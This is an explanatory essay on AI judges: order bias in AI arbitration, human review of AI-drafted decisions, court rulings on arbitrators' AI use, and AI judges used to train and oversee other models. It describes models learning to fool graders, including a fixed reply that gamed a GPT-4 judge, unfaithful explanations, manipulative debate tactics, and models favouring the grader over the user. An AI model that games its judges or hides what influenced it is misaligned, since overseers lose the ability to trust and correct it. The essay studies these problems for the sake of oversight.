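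The timing of the reasons probably matters too. In Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment, the judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, and the defendant's character still swayed them. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges under an improper influence rarely reveal it and can use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. Judges can also leave respectable influences unmentioned. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, but in an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), they typically read the precedents before the statutes, apparently followed the precedents, and seldom said so.

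### What a model's reasons can show

An AI judge can write its reasons before it names a winner. The reasons then become part of the text it uses to choose the winner, so they can affect the result. But they aren't a reliable record of what caused the result. If the judge is biased towards the side presented second, that bias can shape the reasons as well as the verdict.

A model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even where it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 Anthropic study, when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time. Both studies used models that are now old. Newer ones may disclose such influences more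 often, but an institution would have to test that. The legal expert who compared contradictory answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found nothing unsound in any of them, so a well-argued draft in favor of the shop doesn't rule out an equally well-argued one in favor of the customer.

A reader can still check much of the stated reasoning without knowing what caused the model's decision. Every fact in the reasons should have a source in the file, and every authority should exist and support the point it is cited for. The reasons should answer each of the losing party's arguments and put the burden of proof on the right party. A decision for the shop that never mentions the parcel log fails this check, whatever caused the omission.

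Software can do much of the checking. The institution can require an exhibit number after each finding, then have a second model list the arguments in the customer's statement and mark any that the draft leaves unanswered. These checks catch omissions and invented facts, but they can't show that the model gave each piece of evidence the right weight. A draft that discusses the log but relies on the courier's record will pass, even if the model would have relied on the log had it received the statements in the other order.

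### The human who signs

In Shenzhen's courts, the judge makes an initial decision, a large language model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them (Liu and Li, 2024, *How do judges use large language models?*). Liu and Li warn that this may reinforce what the judge already believed, though their experiment with judges gave mixed evidence. The arrangement closely resembles the delegation that made bias worse in Liu's earlier study.

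With the AAA's tool, the model drafts the award and the human arbitrator reviews it. The draft may anchor the arbitrator's judgment. Even a roll of the dice, which carries no information about the case, can influence a criminal sentence, and a draft award usually contains some information and arguments for its conclusion. Disagreeing also takes more work, because the arbitrator has to write a new decision instead of signing the draft.

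Some of the clearest evidence that wrong AI suggestions can mislead human reviewers comes from medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

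Judges don't always defer like this. In a Wisconsin trial, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) randomized whether a judge received a computer-generated risk assessment before deciding on bail. The assessment made little difference to the decisions, though a risk score is easier to ignore than a finished judgment with reasons. Overriding a machine doesn't guarantee impartiality either. Alex Albright (2019) found that judges in Kentucky overrode a recommendation of lenient bail terms more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

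### The JudgeGPT trial

The largest experiment with judges and generative AI took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third only the general course.

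Judges who took the tailored course sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, and those who took the general course sent about 25 more. Courts with more trained judges also closed more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3%. This estimate is less certain than the randomized design suggests, because it compares districts rather than individual judges and covers only one year after the training began.

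Faster decisions might be worse, so the researchers also examined appeals and the quality of the writing. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, but the figure is for appeals filed, and it will take years to learn how many succeed. A losing party also has no reason to appeal over an influence it can't detect.

The study used a GPT model to compare the quality of opinions each judge wrote before and after the trial. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of pairs from judges with the tailored training and 42% from the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model about as often as with each other. However, opinions from judges with the tool contained more AI-generated text, which AI evaluators tend to favour, so this preference may explain some of the improvement. The study also found no sign of more bias in the opinions' language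 about women or religion, though this measure reveals little about who won.

The chat logs give more direct evidence of whether judges deferred to the model. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, and about a fifth asked the model to write up or edit something the judge had already settled. Another fifth delegated matters of substance, such as what to decide or what reasons to give. The tailored training appears to have encouraged judges to make the decision themselves and then have the tool write it up. This keeps the decision with the judge, but it also moves judges towards the Shenzhen arrangement, where the model may supply good reasons for a biased first impression.

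Mehmood and colleagues' trial is good evidence that judges will use an AI tool and may close more cases with it. But they didn't give judges drafts with known errors and count how many the judges caught, so the trial can't show whether human review corrects a draft that favors one party.

### Catching an order effect

A reviewer can't tell from one draft decision whether the order in which the AI read the parties' cases affected the outcome. The reviewer needs the result of a swap test, in which the AI decides the same dispute with that order reversed, preferably with repeats to allow for random variation. If the winner changes with the order, the reviewer should decide from the case file before reading any of the drafts.

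An institution can measure whether its reviewers remove the effect of order by taking closed disputes in which order changes the model's winner and sending each reviewer one of the two drafts at random. If reviewers find for the customer 70% of the time when the draft favours her and 20% when it favours the shop, the draft changes her chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If order changes the model's winner in 18% of all disputes, about 9% of signed decisions will still depend on order. That figure would be zero if reviewers worked independently of the draft.

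Human reviewers would need enough time for each case. Judges in Shenzhen, who have an AI system to assist them, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to Zheng (2026). That is about three every working day.

Help that doesn't propose a winner may be safer. Caplin, Gomberg and Sadka (2024) added a page index to randomly chosen case files in Mexican labour courts, so that judges could find the relevant documents quickly, and changed nothing else. Successful appeals fell by half in complex cases. An AI system could build such an index for the reviewer and withhold its draft until the reviewer has recorded a provisional winner and brief reasons.

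### A Canadian award and an American petition

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (April 2026), the Quebec Superior Court had to decide what happens when an arbitrator relies too heavily on AI. A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider's association gave notice of the dispute nearly three years after the refusal, and the contract allowed 90 days.

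The arbitrator supported his reasoning with three court judgments, an arbitral award and a scholarly article. None of the four decisions existed, and nobody could find the article. The court concluded, without expert evidence, that he had delegated his authority to AI. It set aside his award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

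Quebec law doesn't list the use of AI as a ground for annulment, so the court relied on the ground that the arbitration hadn't followed the agreed procedure. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision, and the court treated writing the reasons as part of making it. It cited an appeal court's earlier observation that people often discover a decision is wrong only when they try to justify it. Arbitrators may still use research assistants and AI tools, and the court left open the possibility of a different outcome if the use is minor or affects only a minor issue.

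The false citations prove that the arbitrator didn't check the text he signed, but not necessarily that he delegated the decision. He could have chosen the winner himself and had a model write the reasons, as judges do in Shenzhen. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice clause, so the dismissal may have been right, and the new arbitrator could well dismiss the claim again.

This reasoning isn't an objection to the AAA's tool, because the parties agree to a preliminary decision by AI. It would apply more naturally to a reviewer who signed the draft without reading it, since the parties also agreed to human review.

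Overreliance on AI is much harder to prove without invented citations, as Law360 noted in June 2026. One example is the arbitration in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, between a consumer and the company behind the games store Steam. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. LaPaglia said in the petition that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip, and that the award contained facts about the games market that neither side had put in evidence.

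LaPaglia's lawyers had someone ask ChatGPT whether a machine had written one paragraph, and the answer was that the style suggested so. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduces this part of the petition. The answer is very weak evidence, because chatbots can't reliably recognise AI-written text. The complaint about facts outside the record is much stronger, and would be serious even if the arbitrator had written every word himself. The federal court lacked jurisdiction to rule on either complaint, because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than $75,000. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) lists nothing after the dismissal in December 2025.

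### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of the records that LaPaglia lacked. It classes systems that help courts apply the law as high-risk. Its explanatory text extends this to alternative dispute resolution only where the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The text also excludes ancillary tasks such as anonymising judgments, so a model that only replaces names would probably not be high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

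From then on, developers will have to examine their training data for certain biases, build in automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Whoever uses the system must assign competent reviewers and tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them. The reviewers must be able to override the output and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. In many cases, a person harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

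Logs could record whether a reviewer opened the exhibits, how long the review took and what changed in the draft. But the Act doesn't mention order effects, and reviewers who know they tend to defer can still have no way to detect such an effect. An institution that wants to know whether its oversight works will have to go beyond the Act's requirements and test that oversight.

### What an appeal corrects

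Appeal courts correct errors of law, keep judges' interpretations consistent and overturn plainly wrong findings of fact. They usually defer to the trial judge on close questions of fact, partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses. A model that decides from documents doesn't have that advantage, so a second adjudicator with the same file can reconsider the whole case without deferring to the model's findings.

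Steven Shavell (1995) argued that appeals can correct errors efficiently, because losing parties often know when a decision was wrong and won't pay to challenge a correct one. This doesn't work when the error comes from the order in which the model read the parties' statements. The customer can see that the decision didn't account for her parcel log, but she can't know that she would have won if the model had read her statement second.

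Arbitration awards usually can't be appealed. Parties choose arbitration partly to get a quick and final result, and the courts hold them to that choice. The Quebec Superior Court explained that a court asked to annul an award can't reconsider the merits, so even a surprising or legally weak award stands if the procedure was sound. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that parties can't widen the grounds for review under the Federal Arbitration Act by contract. They can agree to a private appeal before other arbitrators, which the AAA offers, but the fees would be far too high for a dispute over a $180 refund.

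### A rerun as a first appeal

At the price Soumik reported, a second AI decision would cost about 15 cents even for a long file. A different model would receive the same cleaned file with the parties in reverse order, in a fresh session and without the first decision. If it picked the same winner, the result would stand. Otherwise, a human would decide the case from the file without seeing either AI draft. This would help an institution a lot if it uses a single run, but would add little if it already runs three models in both orders.

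Having a human review the disputes on which two models disagree catches more errors when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong in 15 of every 100 disputes. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 2, and each model's other 13 errors reach a human. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models, both are wrong in about 9, and only 6 of each model's errors reach a human.

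The obvious objection is that parties would keep appealing until they won. A party with a bad case that has a 15% chance in each independent run would win at least one of ten runs about 80% of the time. Even a single rerun would be unfair if it simply replaced the first result, because the loser would get a second chance that the winner never had. The following rules would prevent this:

1. Each dispute gets one rerun, and the institution chooses the model by lot.
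2. Neither party may add evidence or rewrite its statement.
3. The rerun can confirm the first result or send the case to a human, but it can't reverse the result.
4. The human's decision is final, except on the grounds for which a court could set it aside anyway.

These rules still leave repeat players with an advantage. In 1,000 disputes, the first model might wrongly rule against the company in 75 and against the customer in another 75. If the company appeals every loss, only one customer in ten appeals, and errors are independent, a human would re-examine about 64 of the company's wrongful losses and 6 of the customers'. The errors were evenly split before appeal, but those left afterwards would favour companies.

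The institution should therefore run the second decision automatically in every case. The losing party would need to request human review only when both runs agree and it can point to a specific defect in the reasons, such as an unanswered argument, a fact from outside the file or a burden of proof placed on the wrong party. A human can check such a complaint in a few minutes, and the customer can make it in one sentence, such as "The decision never mentions the parcel log."

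## AI judges used to oversee other AI systems

AI developers also use AI judges to oversee their own models. The competing parties are either two answers from one model or two models that argue for opposite answers. The developer uses the verdict to shape how the next model behaves, so its effects extend beyond the dispute.

### Verdicts as a training signal

To train a model with a judge, a developer has the model write two answers to the same request and asks the judge which is better. After many comparisons, the developer adjusts the model to write more answers like the winners. People originally did this judging. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a language model do part of it by picking the answer that better fit a written list of principles.

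A partial judge can do more damage here than in a court because the model adapts to it. Suppose a judge picks official-sounding answers in 62% of comparisons where both answers are equally good. In 100 evenly balanced disputes, this would give the official-sounding side about 12 extra wins. The effect in training can be much larger. Let r(y) be the judge's score for answer y, on a scale where a lead of 0.5 means winning 62% of comparisons. If the developer pursues the usual training objective to its optimum, the new model writes y with probability

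π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the old model's probability of writing y, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds of an official-sounding answer by e⁵, or about 148. If 5% of the old model's answers sounded official, about 89% of the new model's would, even if they are no better. Developers usually stop training before the model reaches this optimum, but a smaller β or a longer run moves it further toward official-sounding answers.

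In this setting, a judge's bias towards answers in a particular position is less dangerous than a bias towards a style of writing. If the developer randomises the order of the answers, a model can't learn to exploit the position bias, so it only adds noise. The style bias doesn't average out, because the model can write in the favoured style every time.

Experiments confirm that models learn to please the judge. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with standard methods and had people check the answers under time pressure. After training, the checkers approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks, although the models had hardly improved at the tasks. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2024) fooled an AI judge with one fixed reply, which ignored the question and imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. It achieved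 a win rate of 86.5% on a popular benchmark. The judge was a version of GPT-4, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions.

### Debate

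A judge who knows less than the model being judged can't easily tell a good answer from a convincing one. To address this, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. If a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, honesty should be the winning strategy. In a 500-page audit with one wrong figure, for example, the honest debater can point to the figure, and the judge only has to check that one figure.

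Irving and his colleagues supported this with a result from complexity theory. A judge who can quickly check a written proof from one adviser can settle the questions in a class called NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle those in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is far larger. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), later theorists have mostly designed rules that constrain the debaters and tell the judge how to evaluate their arguments, so that they can prove the protocol correct. These proofs hold only if the judge gets the last small step right, so a judge who is swayed by jargon at that step may still pick the wrong side.

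Early experiments with debate were encouraging. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time with a debate and 74% with consultancy, in which a single adviser might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without help to 88%, and that of AI judges weaker than the debaters from 48% to 76%.

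In these experiments the debaters could quote a text that the judge hadn't seen, which may explain much of the benefit. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But debate reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. A judge overseeing a more capable model often has all the material but can't follow it.

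*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested a weak judge that labeled a stronger model's answers as right or wrong for use in training. The judge could see each answer, yet debate still produced better labels than consultancy or the answer alone. Debate's value therefore doesn't depend entirely on text hidden from the judge.

A separate question is whether debate can change a judge's mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used contested claims, including some about COVID-19, on which people already had strong views. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges given personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), about half the judges began with the correct belief and half with the wrong one, which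 separates what they learned from the debate from what they already knew. The human judges corrected their mistakes, but the weaker models did not. This weakens the case for using a cheap model to judge stronger ones, although such a judge could still produce better labels on average even if it rarely abandons a mistaken belief.

The success of oversight also depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured oversight in four games when the overseen system was 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about 91%. The overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% in the other three games. All four rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

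### Sixty-eight debates about detective stories

These experiments mostly tested whether debate helps when the debaters simply argue their case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and four colleagues at Brown University tested what happens when one side also uses rhetorical tricks.

They took four short detective stories with known culprits. In each, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. Each side gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

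- Anchoring: it keeps returning to the facts stated in its opening.
- Fallacies: it relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon: it uses legal or forensic language that adds nothing.
- Verbosity: it makes the same case at greater length.

Each story had 17 debates, made up of one plain debate and two versions of each manipulation for each side, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate without reading the story, then chose the culprit. They earned a $0.50 bonus if they were right.

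The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. This is half the difference between the first speaker's win rate when its own side was manipulative (67%) and when the other side was (50%). Estimates for individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study can't show which ones work.

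However, the first speaker won 71% of the plain debates, so it gained nothing by manipulating, and the whole shift may have come from the second speaker. This comparison is rough because only 72 people judged plain debates.

Two features of the design affect how far the result applies to real debates. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and none away from it. The measured shift therefore comes from tricks selected because they worked, although training a model to win debates would select tricks in much the same way. The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent could not reply to the manipulation. Debate is supposed to work because the other side can point out fallacies.

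Readers weren't very good at spotting the tricks. About 55% reported bias in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the plain ones. The 30% who identified the manipulative side chose it less often than other readers did (48% versus 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit.

The gap by speaking order noted earlier (63% accuracy with the true side first, 41% with it second) was larger than the effect of any manipulation. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. But the researchers always put the true side first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the orders also means comparing different stories. Among the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. Even if order had no effect, random assignment would put the true side first in the two easiest stories one time in six. The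 reported probability of less than 0.001 overstates the certainty because it was calculated as if each judge were independent evidence. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of order from differences between the stories.

Overall, the judges were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. This suggests that Khan's 88% depends on favourable conditions. His judges could see which of the debaters' quotations had been confirmed as genuine by software, while the Brown study's readers had to trust each side's selection of facts. The 52% result doesn't show that debate is useless, because no group judged without a debate and the stories pitted the culprit against a particularly misleading suspect.

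### What carries over from courts

Courts give each side the same opportunity to speak. The detective debates gave each side three turns but not the same number of words, and verbosity had the largest estimated effect. A developer can cap the length of each turn and have software check every quotation, as Khan and his colleagues did.

Speaking order in a debate is harder to randomise than answer order in a swap test, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the argument it answers. The developer has to either run a new debate with the order reversed or have both models write each turn before seeing the other's. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compared these formats and found that taking turns favoured the second debater, the opposite of the apparent bias in the detective stories. Developers therefore need to measure the direction of the bias for each judge and format.

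The same study found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. This helps honest debaters, even when they are wrong.

The company that trains a model normally also picks the judge, and often builds it, which a court would treat as judging one's own case. Using a judge from a different developer avoids this conflict and keeps the judge from favoring phrasing typical of its own model, though models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. A model also adapts to the judge used to train it, so the developer should keep a second judge out of training entirely. If the new model's win rate keeps rising with the first judge but not with the second, the model is probably learning the first judge's preferences.

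Courts publish decisions so that outsiders can criticise them. A developer could likewise publish an AI judge's instructions, a random sample of its verdicts and its flip rates. But companies tend to keep the details of their training secret, so the practical alternative is to let outside assessors see them. This works only if the company can't suppress the assessors' findings.

### Assessors the company can't veto

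Two developers agreed terms with outside assessors in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, including METR. Two of the others have described their terms. Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research did so in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

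| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", for six people | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks | Selected models, training data and records, for six people over four months |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
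| What the assessor can reveal about the limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and when OpenAI refused to confirm something |

In its first report under these terms, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low. But it also wrote that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a conclusion that a company with a veto might well have blocked.

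According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, noted few such gaps. When a committee of the British parliament asked for the missing material, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A court that published its verdict but sealed most of the evidence would face the same complaint. The redactions may still be justified, since Anthropic says the information could speed up other developers.

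OpenAI's terms are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. One critic told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce will at least give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management can compare that version with the redacted one.

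The payment and selection of assessors raise the same doubts as those of arbitrators. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out assessors who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, so it has one less reason to favour the company. But OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and will decide how much access they get in a larger assessment planned for 2027, which gives Transluce some reason to stay on good terms with it.

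None of these agreements is specifically about AI judges, though Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control. An assessor could test a judge used in training by running swap tests on a few thousand pairs of answers, adding jargon or length to one side, and publishing the flip rates. Those figures would reveal neither the training data nor the model, so a company would have little excuse for redacting them.
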